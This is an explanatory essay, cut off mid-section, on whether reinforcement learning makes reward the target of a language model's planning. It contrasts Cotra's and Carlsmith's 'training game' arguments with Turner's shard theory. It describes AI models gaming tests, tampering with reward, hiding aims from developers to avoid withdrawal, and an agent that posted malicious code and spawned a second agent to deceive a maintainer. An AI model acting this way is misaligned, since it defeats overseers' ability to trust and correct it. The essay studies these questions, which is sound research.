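# Does reinforcement learning make reward the goal of a language model's planning?

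## What it would mean for reward to become a model's goal

Many language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. A grader gives each of the model's attempts at a task a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of unit tests, a person, another language model, or a reward model, a network trained to imitate people's ratings. Researchers disagree about what this training does to a model that can plan. Some expect its planning to end up aimed at reward, or at whatever outcome earns it. Others hold that reward only strengthens whatever was going on inside the model when it scored well, which leaves habits tied to particular contexts. The difference matters most where nobody is grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking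 via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that works for a grader's approval has nothing to anchor its behaviour once the grader is gone.

The standard example comes from coding agents. Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that converts dates from one calendar to another, and the test file checks four dates. The agent writes a function with four special cases, each of which returns the answer that the test expects. The function is useless for any other date, but it passes all the tests, and the agent gets full reward. Real agents do cheat in this way, but the finished code looks the same whether or not the agent was after the reward. The agent may instead have been trying to make the tests pass, with no thought of scores or training. Or it may not have been trying to do anything, and writing special cases may simply be what the network does when a function is hard and the expected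 outputs are in view.

### Training and internal search

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Some of those documents discuss machine learning, so the model can know about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the many variants of reinforcement learning to four steps: draw some prompts, have the model generate several responses to each, have an outside source label the responses good or bad, and train the model on the results. They add that the model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise there are no successful responses to reinforce. Similarly, a way of cheating that the model never tries in training earns no reward there.

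Reward can be the goal of a model's planning only if the model plans. A model plans, or searches internally, when it compares possible actions by their expected results, either in its activations (the numbers that pass through the network) or in its written reasoning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective it represents internally. Good results aren't enough to show that a system is an optimizer, because the definition concerns the system's structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. The paper also distinguishes the objective that training uses to select a model from the objective, if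 any, that the model's own search uses. For example, a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to search for red things if every door in its training mazes is red.

The clearest mechanistic evidence of learned search comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the agent, which had no built-in planner, formed internal plans that predicted the long-term effects of its moves. Intervening on those plans changed what the agent did, and its planning procedure strongly resembled a search from both ends of the problem.

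The evidence is thinner for language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a noun still to come. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the information that researchers can read from their internal states. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the model's state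 at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63% of samples. The other models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

Representing a future word falls short of comparing courses of action. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models keep information about correct continuations they do not use. This is slightly closer to comparison, but a model could keep an alternative without weighing it. In written reasoning, however, a model can list its options and compare them explicitly, so any claim that today's language models plan for reward is best supported when it is about this kind of planning.

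### What the update does

The algorithms that train language models on graded tasks mostly belong to the policy-gradient family. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic rule:

change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled answer

or, in symbols, Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(y | x), where θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt and y for the answer.

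- The sampled answer y is everything the model generated in response to the prompt. If the model reasons in writing before it produces code, the reasoning is part of y.
- The gradient of its log-probability is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this answer becomes more likely. The same quantity drives ordinary training on examples, except that in this case the model wrote the example itself.
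- The advantage A is the reward minus a baseline, which is usually the average reward of comparable attempts. An answer that beats the baseline becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely. Some algorithms also rescale the advantage; GRPO, a popular one, divides it by the spread of rewards among the attempts at the same prompt.
- The learning rate η is a positive number, normally very small, that sets the size of the step.

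In a simple example, a model can answer a prompt in two ways. With probability 0.1 it cheats by special-casing the tests and gets a reward of 1. With probability 0.9 it works honestly and gets an average reward of 0.3, for example because three in ten honest attempts pass. A single parameter, s, is the log-odds of cheating, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of cheating. A small increase in s raises the log-probability of a cheating answer at the rate 1 − p = 0.9 and lowers that of an honest answer at the rate p = 0.1.

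The average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which can serve as the baseline. A cheating attempt then has an advantage of 0.63 and moves s by η × 0.63 × 0.9 = 0.567η. An honest attempt has an average advantage of −0.07 and moves s by η × (−0.07) × (−0.1) = 0.007η. Cheating turns up one time in ten, so the expected change in the log-odds is

0.1 × 0.567η + 0.9 × 0.007η = 0.063η.

The general formula is η × p × (1 − p) × (reward for cheating − average reward for honest work), or η × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7. The baseline does not affect this expected value, but it reduces the noise from one sample to the next. The size of the step also depends on how the network represents the choice. If each kind of answer has a separate adjustable score, as in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025), the change in the log-odds doubles from 0.063η to 0.126η and its direction stays the same.

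With a learning rate of 1, one average update raises p, the probability of cheating, from 0.1 to about 0.106, and twenty updates raise it above 0.5. This rate simplifies the arithmetic but is far too large for a real model. The growth speeds up because p × (1 − p) rises from 0.09 to its maximum of 0.25 as p approaches 0.5. If p = 0, the expected change is zero, however large the reward for cheating.

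Williams proved that updates of this form point, on average, in a direction that increases expected reward. This result describes the training procedure, and it does not imply that the model itself aims at reward. Reward enters the rule once, as part of a number that multiplies the gradient, and the rule has no term for what the model was aiming at when it produced the answer.

Very different models can therefore receive the same reward. Suppose two models each special-case the tests one time in ten. The habitual model writes special cases by learned association when the function is hard and the expected outputs are visible. The calculating model writes them because it works out that a script will count the passing tests and give four special cases the same score as a general solution. Both models write the same code and get the same reward of 1 and the same advantage of 0.63.

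Their parameters will change differently, because the gradient runs through whatever computation produced the answer. In the habitual model, the update tends to strengthen the association. In the calculating model, it tends to strengthen the reasoning about the script, and if that reasoning was written out, it also makes those words more likely. Both models now cheat slightly more often on this prompt. They would behave differently on a task where the expected outputs are visible but the script also checks dates that the model cannot see. The habitual model would still cheat, but the calculating model's reasoning would lead it away from cheating.

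### Where a planner could aim

Several events separate a piece of finished work from its effect on the model. If the agent does the task, the tests pass. When they pass, the grader computes a high score. Training uses the score to update the parameters, and the developer eventually deploys the model that comes out. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, draw a causal graph along these lines for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. They then ask where on the graph a given motivation sits. A planner could aim at any link, and each aim would show in a different choice:

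| Link in the chain | What a planner aiming there tries to bring about | A choice that would reveal the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | Code that works | It writes correct code even though a faulty test then fails |
| Tests passed | Passing tests | It special-cases the faulty test but ignores a chance to raise the score directly |
| Score computed | A high number from the grader | It uses a bug that sets the score to the maximum while the tests fail |
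| Parameters updated | Reinforcement of its present behaviour | It ignores a score that training is going to discard |
| Model deployed | Influence for itself in the deployed model | It turns down a high score that would lead developers to withdraw it |

The last row is the basis of a proposed experiment in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, a model that aims at reward would accept, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that aims at influence in deployment would decline and keep its aim hidden.

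The chain can also branch. For example, a model might aim at the copy of the score in a log file. If it can edit the file, it can achieve this without affecting training. Otherwise, its best plan may be to pass the tests, and it will then behave like a model that aims at the score itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the score into the reward for a whole episode and the return on a single action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later ones discounted. When the only reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, pursuing either one leads to the same behavior. A model might also have a long-term goal beyond the end of the chain, and want to be deployed only because deployment would help it reach that goal.

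Other models don't aim at any link. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" broadly enough to include a tendency to close open brackets in code. A kludge is a collection of narrow motives and habits like this one, which together earn high reward in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives hardcoding test cases and flattering the user as examples.

In ordinary training, the links from completing the task to updating the model change together. For this reason, *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists several parts of the reward process that a model might aim at (the data the grader sees, the rating, the update itself) but treats them as one for most purposes. Special-casing separates completing the task from the later links. An agent that submits a date function it knows is broken was not aiming only at completing the task. It could have been aiming at any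 of the later links, or acting out of habit.

### The two views

The target view holds that training makes the model's planning aim at reward or at the rewarded outcome. A planner with that aim does well on every graded task, including unfamiliar ones, so training should favour it over a planner whose aim matches reward only some of the time. Carlsmith treats the view as a substantive hypothesis that the structure of the training process does not settle. He still thinks it is natural to give priority to goals in the vicinity of reward, because such goals do lead to highly rewarded behaviour.

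On the reinforcement view, reward only strengthens the computations that preceded it, whatever those were aimed at. Turner (2022) argues for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target*, based on the form of the update rule. If a robot is thinking about trash when it gets reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its trash-related computations, but does not create thoughts about reward just because reward arrived. Turner accepts that capable agents may come to care about reward to some extent, but expects other motives to be stronger.

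The two camps do not always have the same link in mind. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. In the broad form of the target view, the goal may be the rewarded outcome. A coding agent that planned to pass tests but left the scoring program alone would support that view, yet it need not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A finding that models plan to pass tests by any available means would therefore support the broad target view without contradicting Turner's denial.

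### Reward hacking, reward tampering and reward-seeking

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well by a route that the designers did not intend. The term describes what a model does, but not why. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the reward function used in training rewards behaviour that the developers did not want, as when a boat in a racing game learns to circle and collect power-ups. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, as when it answers a request for a haiku with many nature words with the line "Tree tree tree tree tree". A model can learn to flatter because its reward model overvalued flattery, without cheating on any stated task, and it can cheat on a stated task without a faulty reward having taught it to. Cheating in everyday use is therefore weak evidence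 about what earned reward in training.

Reward tampering means altering the process that computes or delivers the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds. An agent can interfere with the reward function, for instance by rewriting the scoring program or influencing the feedback that trains it, or it can interfere with the information the function receives. The paper explicitly excludes gaming a reward function that stays intact. The four special cases in the date function are gaming, since the tests run exactly as written. An agent that deleted the tests would be close to the border between gaming and tampering, because the tests are part of the grader.

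Reward-seeking means choosing actions according to beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree that depends on context. A model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but never do so in ordinary chat. Their definition requires the model to represent the grader or the oversight process, whereas Turner's definition of a reward optimizer depends only on which choices the agent makes. Reward-seeking can be terminal, where the model wants reward for its own sake, or instrumental, where reward is a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Carlsmith compares the terminal kind to an employee who simply likes getting good performance reviews and the instrumental kind to one who wants them to get a raise.

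Any of these can occur without the others. Højmark and colleagues' post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), which accompanies their paper, describes a model that always adds a skip marker to difficult tests. It hacks its reward out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about how the reward is computed. The model that writes special cases out of habit also hacks its reward without such reasoning, and it leaves the grader untouched, so its hacking involves neither reward-seeking nor tampering. A reward-seeker whose grader is hard to fool may do only honest work, because it believes honest work will earn the reward.

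An AI can also tamper with its reward for reasons other than getting a high score. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might want control of its reward button only to ensure that nobody uses it to change its values. Such an AI might switch the button off, which would be tampering even though it would receive no reward.

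## The case that the model's planning comes to aim at reward

Ajeya Cotra made a detailed case for the target view in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2022). She imagines a company, Magma, training a model, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and is then trained by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with people and automatic checks supplying the reward. Magma wants Alex to be honest and obedient, but Cotra expects it to "play the training game". It would make its behaviour look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers, and knowingly disregard their intentions whenever that earned more reward. She assumes that Alex is a creative planner, able to advance science by itself, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety precautions.

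### A weak claim and a strong claim

This prediction covers both forms of the target view: the weak claim that the model's planning comes to aim at the rewarded outcome, and the strong claim that it aims at the reward signal itself. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a model that gets reward for collecting gold coins. He calls the model a training saint if it wants the coins themselves, because it then wants exactly what training rewards. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward and collects coins to get it. (An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well.) If both models could edit the record of their rewards, only the reward-seeker would have a reason to. Carlsmith points out that Cotra's definition of the training game does not clearly separate these two kinds of model.

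A training saint can still behave badly. If the goal that developers specified is passing tests, it will special-case a faulty one.

Public warnings often don't make clear which claim they rest on. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton argued that this kind of training gives a model an incentive to score highly but doesn't teach it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had tested. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub, then created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code to its maintainer.

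That agent went to great lengths to bring about an outcome, which fits the weak claim. But the challenge came from its instructions, and Field's account doesn't show it planning for a score. Hinton remarked that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended, and supporters of the reinforcement view would agree.

### Systems built to plan for reward

Some systems plan for reward because engineers built them to. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the environment, another predicts how an action will change it, and the last predicts how much reward a state brings. Before each move, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions and looks for the one that maximises

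r̂(s₁) + r̂(s₂) + … + r̂(s_H)

where s₁ to s_H are the states it predicts for the next H steps and r̂ is its estimate of the reward in each.

The learning algorithm matters here. Hubinger and colleagues explain that training a component to predict reward corrects its wrong predictions even when they happen to produce good behaviour. A policy-gradient update doesn't make this correction, and would strengthen the mistaken aim of the agent that searches for red things as long as every door is red.

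Even PlaNet pursues only its own estimate of reward, which can be wrong in situations unlike its training. According to Ngo and colleagues, improving the agent's predictions about the environment could then make it pursue the wrong thing more competently. They also say it is unclear what PlaNet's reward predictor represents. It may respond to features of the scene that usually accompany reward, in which case the agent is planning for those features.

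A language model trained by policy gradients has no component that must predict reward, and no built-in search to maximise the prediction. It could learn the pieces. Ngo and colleagues cite agents in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the results of their actions, although nobody had trained them to make predictions. A language model would have to learn the aim as well, and the fact that reinforcement learning pushes reward upwards does not show that it will. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between training and the model's goal as two nested maximisations:

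θ* = argmax over θ of E[R(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of G_θ(π)

In the inner optimization, the model chooses the behaviour π_θ that best achieves its own goal, G_θ. In the outer optimization, training chooses the parameters θ whose behaviour earns the most reward, R. Training never compares goals directly, so G_θ matters only through the behaviour it produces. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A planner whose goal is light and one whose goal is button presses will both press the button as often as they can and earn the maximum reward. Even perfect training could not distinguish them in that environment, and real training falls short of the maximum.

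Supporters of the target view therefore need reasons to think training will favour aims close to reward over other aims that also do well in training. They start from what a language model already knows.

### The model already knows about graders

Cotra expects that a model in Alex's position would see that it was in training as easily as it would see that dropped objects fall, because people keep scoring its work and part of that work is programming and machine-learning research. A version of GPT-4 from March 2023 already had some knowledge of this kind. It correctly answered 85% of the questions that Ngo and colleagues asked about its own architecture and training.

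Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between modelling the training objective, where a system represents it as a fact about the world, and internalising it, where the system adopts it as its goal. A system that only models the objective may use its search to pursue something else. Hubinger and colleagues also describe how training could alter the system's goal so that it points to the system's existing representation of the objective. The argument for the target view is that a pretrained language model needs only this small change, because it already has a concept of a grader and some ability to plan, and training only has to connect them.

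Carlsmith gives a rough estimate of how small the change could be. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), any of which could serve as a goal, then 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, making a given concept the goal of the model's planning would take about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

This estimate covers how much space the connection would take up, but not whether training would find it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so a goal has to be "reachable", which Hubinger and colleagues use to mean that a path of more or less steady improvement leads to it. A partial connection between planning and the concept of reward may bring no improvement. They also expect a system trained from scratch to learn simpler stand-in goals first, because aiming at the training objective requires the extra ability to work out how those stand-ins relate to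 it. Pretraining weakens that objection, because a language model has much of this ability before reinforcement learning begins.

A bigger problem is that the same 50 parameters could point to helpfulness or obedience. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. As the argument predicts, its training seems to have connected to a concept the model already had, but that concept was closer to obedience than to reward. Reward could become the goal because connecting to it takes so few parameters, but that doesn't make it more likely than helpfulness or obedience.

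The model may also start reinforcement learning with some other long-term goal. If it knows what training rewards, expects low scores to change its goal, and expects that threat to end one day, it already has a reason to score well. Giving it a new goal would then do little to raise its scores. The model would plan for reward, but only as a means to its original goal.

### Most other aims sometimes cost reward

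Ngo and colleagues offer a rule of thumb to explain why a model might learn to aim at reward rather than at a related goal. All else equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. A preference for short programs raises reward on some coding tasks and lowers it on others. Wanting tests to pass helps wherever there are tests, but it doesn't help with writing an essay that a reward model will score. Working out what the grader will score highly, and producing it, raises reward on all of these tasks.

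Developers can add to this pressure. In Carlsmith's example, a model has become curious because curiosity usually earned reward. If developers put it in situations where following its curiosity scores badly, training will weaken the curiosity. They cannot do the same to a model that aims at reward on the episode, because that aim leads to low reward only when the model makes a mistake.

The same reasoning applies when graders change. A model that keeps working for its 2023 grader in 2024 will lose reward wherever the two graders disagree. Carlsmith therefore thinks training is more likely to produce a model that works for whichever grader will actually score it. This moves the argument part of the way from the weak claim to the strong one. If the tasks share no single rewarded outcome, an aim that covers them all must be more abstract, such as "whatever this grader rewards".

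Ngo and colleagues also consider goals tied to the physical process that delivers reward, such as maximising the number a human supervisor records. A model might acquire such a goal by exploiting flaws in its feedback, since each success could reinforce a tendency to think about how to influence that feedback. This could happen even with a well-designed reward function, because tampering with the process can earn high reward under any function.

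The weak point is the phrase "all else equal", because a planner that aims at reward has to work out, for every task, which actions will bring it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simpler goals save this effort. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that an injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas real children avoid it because they dislike pain. Similarly, an agent that dislikes failing tests doesn't have to think about how test results become a score. The saving may be modest for a language model that reasons at length and can read the test file, but it counts in favour of aiming at earlier steps in the chain that leads to reward, such as passing tests.

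Doing what the designers intended also competes with reward as a possible goal, because it earns reward whenever the grader judges correctly, which is most of the time in good training environments.

### Graders make mistakes

Cotra replies that an honest model earns as much reward as a model that tracks the grader when the grader is right, but less when the grader is wrong. She asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding the fact. Honesty could earn as much as tracking the grader only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more. More careful graders would change which mistakes Alex could exploit, but some mistakes would remain.

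Such mistakes are easy to find even in simple tasks. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was trained to grab a ball using people's ratings of its attempts. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, and it got high reward because it looked as if it was holding the ball when it wasn't.

How much this matters depends on how often graders make mistakes and how much reward the model loses by paying attention to them. For example, suppose the grader makes an exploitable mistake on 2% of tasks, and exploiting it raises the reward on those tasks from 0 to 1. Tracking the grader then earns an extra 0.02 per task on average. If thinking about the grader distracts the model enough to lose 0.03 per task, an honest model that doesn't track the grader earns more reward on average.

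Training can also strengthen grader-tracking only if the model sometimes tries it. In the one-parameter formula, η × p × (1 − p) × the difference in reward, let p now be the probability that the model tracks its grader. With an average difference of 0.02, the results are:

| Starting probability of tracking the grader | Expected first change in the log-odds | Updates needed to reach one half, if η = 1 |
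|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018η | about 660 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002η | about 50,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

The comparison between the rows matters more than the counts, which again depend on an unrealistic learning rate. Knowledge from pretraining probably keeps the starting probability above zero. This is one reason the target view is more plausible for language models than for an agent that begins with random moves. But a behavior that the model rarely samples and that has only a small advantage takes a long time to become common, and training may end first.

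When Cotra says that training "incentivizes" the game, she means only that playing it would earn more reward. She separately thinks that training would find this strategy. Part of her reason appears in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, which discuss a model, Alex, that tries a security exploit and gets a high score. She writes that the update would strengthen "whatever moved Alex to try this kind of act".

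That wording is also consistent with the other view, because Alex may have acted from a habit, such as agreeing with whoever is speaking. A habit that appeared only on the 2% of tasks with faulty grading would collect all of the extra reward without the model ever considering its grader. Turner's objections to the target view start from this point.

Grader mistakes also support the weak claim more than the strong one. Special-casing a faulty test serves either aim, so training can separate the two only if it offers ways to raise the score directly, such as editing the file where the grader records it. Cotra thinks such opportunities may be rare. She is unsure how often Alex would take them, because Magma might later discover the trick and punish it.

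### Varied training favours planning

In the appendices, Cotra argues that a model trained on a limited range of tasks can get by on rules of thumb, and that developers might even be able to arrange those tasks so that being helpful and honest always earned the most reward. If the tasks are many, unfamiliar and tricky, she expects the model to do better by working from the question "How can I figure out how to maximize reward in this episode?" The advantage would grow with the share of situations that were new to the model.

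Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of why variety favours planning. Training has a fixed amount of optimisation to spend, P, measured by how many times it can halve the set of possible solutions. The environment contains N kinds of task, and each needs a different solution. Training can spend its budget on tuning a solution to each kind of task, or on building a search that finds solutions when the model runs. If a search that contributes x units costs f(x) to build, each kind of task gets

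(P − f(x)) / N + x

Tuning has to be divided among all N kinds of task, but search helps with every one. Suppose the budget P is 10,000, and a search that supplies x units to each task uses x² of it. With 10 kinds of task, the best search supplies 5 units to each task and tuning supplies 997.5. With 100 kinds, the best search supplies 50 units and tuning 75. With 200, it is best to put the whole budget into search.

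This is a good reason to expect varied training to produce planning, but the formula doesn't specify what the search aims at. A model that plans to do what the user asked would benefit from variety just as much as one that plans to get reward.

Some researchers think varied training would instead make the intended goal easier to learn. Cotra describes an agent trained to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow in training, and afterwards the agent went for yellow objects instead of gems. Training with gems of many colours would have made colour useless as a guide. Perhaps feedback from many kinds of people, with different biases, would likewise teach a model to ignore the biases and be honest. Cotra accepts that errors might partly cancel out, since the model often couldn't tell who was grading it. But she doubts that this would stop it from recognising that it was in training.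 It could look for clues about the grader, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone.

The effect of varied tasks depends on the graders. If they judge accurately across all the tasks, variety removes accidental aims such as "yellow" and leaves both the intended goal and the pursuit of reward. If they share mistakes that a model can predict, pursuing the intended goal starts to lose reward as well. Planning would therefore be most likely to aim at reward if training added more kinds of task while keeping the same flawed reward model. Ngo and colleagues add that variety won't remove every accidental aim, because some, such as acquiring resources, are useful in many tasks.

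Cotra does not treat the strong claim as settled. She finds it "very plausible" that Alex would end up with a complicated set of motives, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and left them wanting companionship and prestige. But she doubts that anyone can say in advance how training will fall short of producing a model that plays the training game. Her appendices describe evidence that would change her view. Researchers would have to show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach something else, such as purple objects. They would need many such successes in different domains.

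This test is demanding for sceptics, but it tests the strong claim poorly. Approaching red objects is the rewarded outcome, so a model that did so would support the weak claim at most. A habit of moving towards red would produce the same behaviour without any plan to get reward.

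## The case that reward only strengthens the computations that earned it

Alex Turner's objection to the target view starts from habits like these. In 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and had a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. By his own account, he had believed that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward more or less by definition, as textbooks in the field also said. He wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* after changing his mind.

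The essay makes three claims. The first is that reward is a signal that changes a model, and that the model won't necessarily pursue it. The second is that a reward function is a schedule for these changes rather than a statement of a goal. The third is a prediction that, in practice, training by policy gradients will not produce agents whose main goal is their reward signal. This prediction could be wrong even if Turner is right about what reward is and does.

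### What reward does to a model

Turner gives the example of going for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Researchers call this credit assignment, and in policy-gradient training the gradient does it. The diner might have thought that it would be fun to see everyone, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that it was time to take out a wallet to pay. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the diner had also thought about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have received credit too, and after enough such meals the diner would care more about reward itself. Even then, some of the credit would go to thoughts about finding the shop.

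In November 2022, Turner corrected his essay's slightly exaggerated claim that reward strengthens only computations already in the network. An update can also connect parts of a network that had not worked together before. The diner might have a prediction that pizza will be rewarding and a separate routine for paying, and credit assignment could connect the two into a new motive. Turner thinks updates more easily follow concepts and lines of reasoning already in use. For example, someone who runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can quickly learn to run from large furry animals in general. The correction still matters because the argument that training could connect a language model's planning to its concept of a grader depends on such new connections.

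Some theorems seem to promise more than this. They prove that certain learning algorithms end up with behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. One such algorithm, value iteration, stores an estimated value V for every state of the world and repeatedly recalculates each one from its neighbours:

V(state) ← the largest value, over all actions, of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Turner's example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and is 100 steps away, and γ is 0.99, its current value to the agent is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 1,000, or about 366. Staying at home and eating pizza for a reward of 1 per step is worth only 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent sets off to find the drug.

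Most people never make this trip, because people don't learn by visiting every state of the world. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. Likewise, a model trained with policy gradients learns nothing from a trip it never makes. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a language model to tamper with its reward. They don't rule it out either, since a model that knows what a grader is may think of tampering without an exhaustive search.

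### Why a reward function does not state a goal

A reward function doesn't have to measure how good each outcome is, though developers often talk as if it does. Turner thinks the most prominent counterexample is reward shaping, the practice of giving reward for intermediate steps. If a coding agent almost never passes its tests, its developers might give it 0.2 for any program that runs without crashing and 1 for a program that passes. They add the 0.2 because nearly every attempt would otherwise score zero, so nearly every advantage would be zero and the model would learn almost nothing. They don't believe that five programs that run but fail the tests are as good as one that passes, which is what the rewards would imply if they measured value.

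The numbers in a reward function are also a poor guide to how strongly training will affect a model. In the one-parameter example, cheating earns 0.7 more than honest work however often the model cheats, but the expected change in the log-odds of cheating is 0.175η when the model cheats half the time and only about 0.007η when it cheats 99% of the time.

Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise and instead ask which computations each reward will reinforce. A supporter of the target view can accept most of this and still disagree with Turner about what goal the model's own search will pursue. Hubinger and colleagues had already distinguished that goal, whatever it is, from the reward that training maximises.

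### Why other aims might come first

Turner's prediction depends largely on timing. Training strengthens his trash-collecting robot's thoughts about trash for a long time before the robot understands that a button delivers its reward. By then, it has no obvious reason to want the button. It can foresee that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and that a robot devoted to pressing buttons would leave trash on the floor, which is a bad result by what it cares about now. Turner suggests that people avoid becoming addicts for similar reasons, because they care about things, such as their dogs, that an addict would neglect.

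This argument works only for an agent that can foresee how training would change it. A less capable agent might press the button while exploring, and the reward would make it more likely to press it again. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the effects of pressing it. That may be difficult with coding agents, which often work in the same file system as their tests.

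Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but humans do not spend their lives trying to maximise it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, as in the example of the lamp and its button. Mistaken graders weaken this reply, because they break the correlation between reward and the things that would otherwise accompany it.

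Some of the human evidence does not favour Turner. He accepts that some people pursue rewarding experiences strongly and that many do so weakly. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were really hungry. His own example of a reward optimizer's choice is preferring reward without pizza to pizza without reward, so people's preference for the pleasure would count against him if pleasure were the brain's reward signal. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure and the reward signal are related.

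### How shards form

Shard theory offers an explanation of what trained agents do if reward does not become their goal. Turner's essay is part of *Shard Theory*, a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) that began as an account of human values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and pushes towards particular results. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come up more readily in similar situations, and the person develops a shard for friendship.

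Turner applied the theory to AI in a story about a robot whose makers want it to value diamonds. The robot has already learned the concept of a diamond from pretraining and how to move around from imitating people. Its makers then train it with policy gradients, rewarding it when it goes near a diamond.

When the robot first walks up to a diamond, many parts of its network are active, including its representations of the diamond and of the wall behind it. Over a batch of attempts, the updates strengthen whatever distinguishes the attempts that earned reward from those that didn't. The wall was there in both, so it gets little credit. The simplest useful change is a rule like "if a diamond is in view, move towards it". "Move towards shiny objects" would earn just as much reward, so the makers replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the robot for approaching them. At this point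 the robot doesn't know it is in training, so it cannot be behaving well just to protect some other aim.

The rule starts out as a reflex. The makers then set harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. In a maze, the robot has to act before it can see the diamond. Training now favours versions of the shard that respond to a predicted diamond and use the robot's ability to plan. In shard theory's terms, the shard "bids" for plans that lead to diamonds, meaning it makes the robot more likely to choose them. Other shards bid for other plans.

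A simple way to picture the bidding is to give each plan a score:

score of a plan = the sum, over all shards, of (how active the shard is) × (how strongly it favours the plan)

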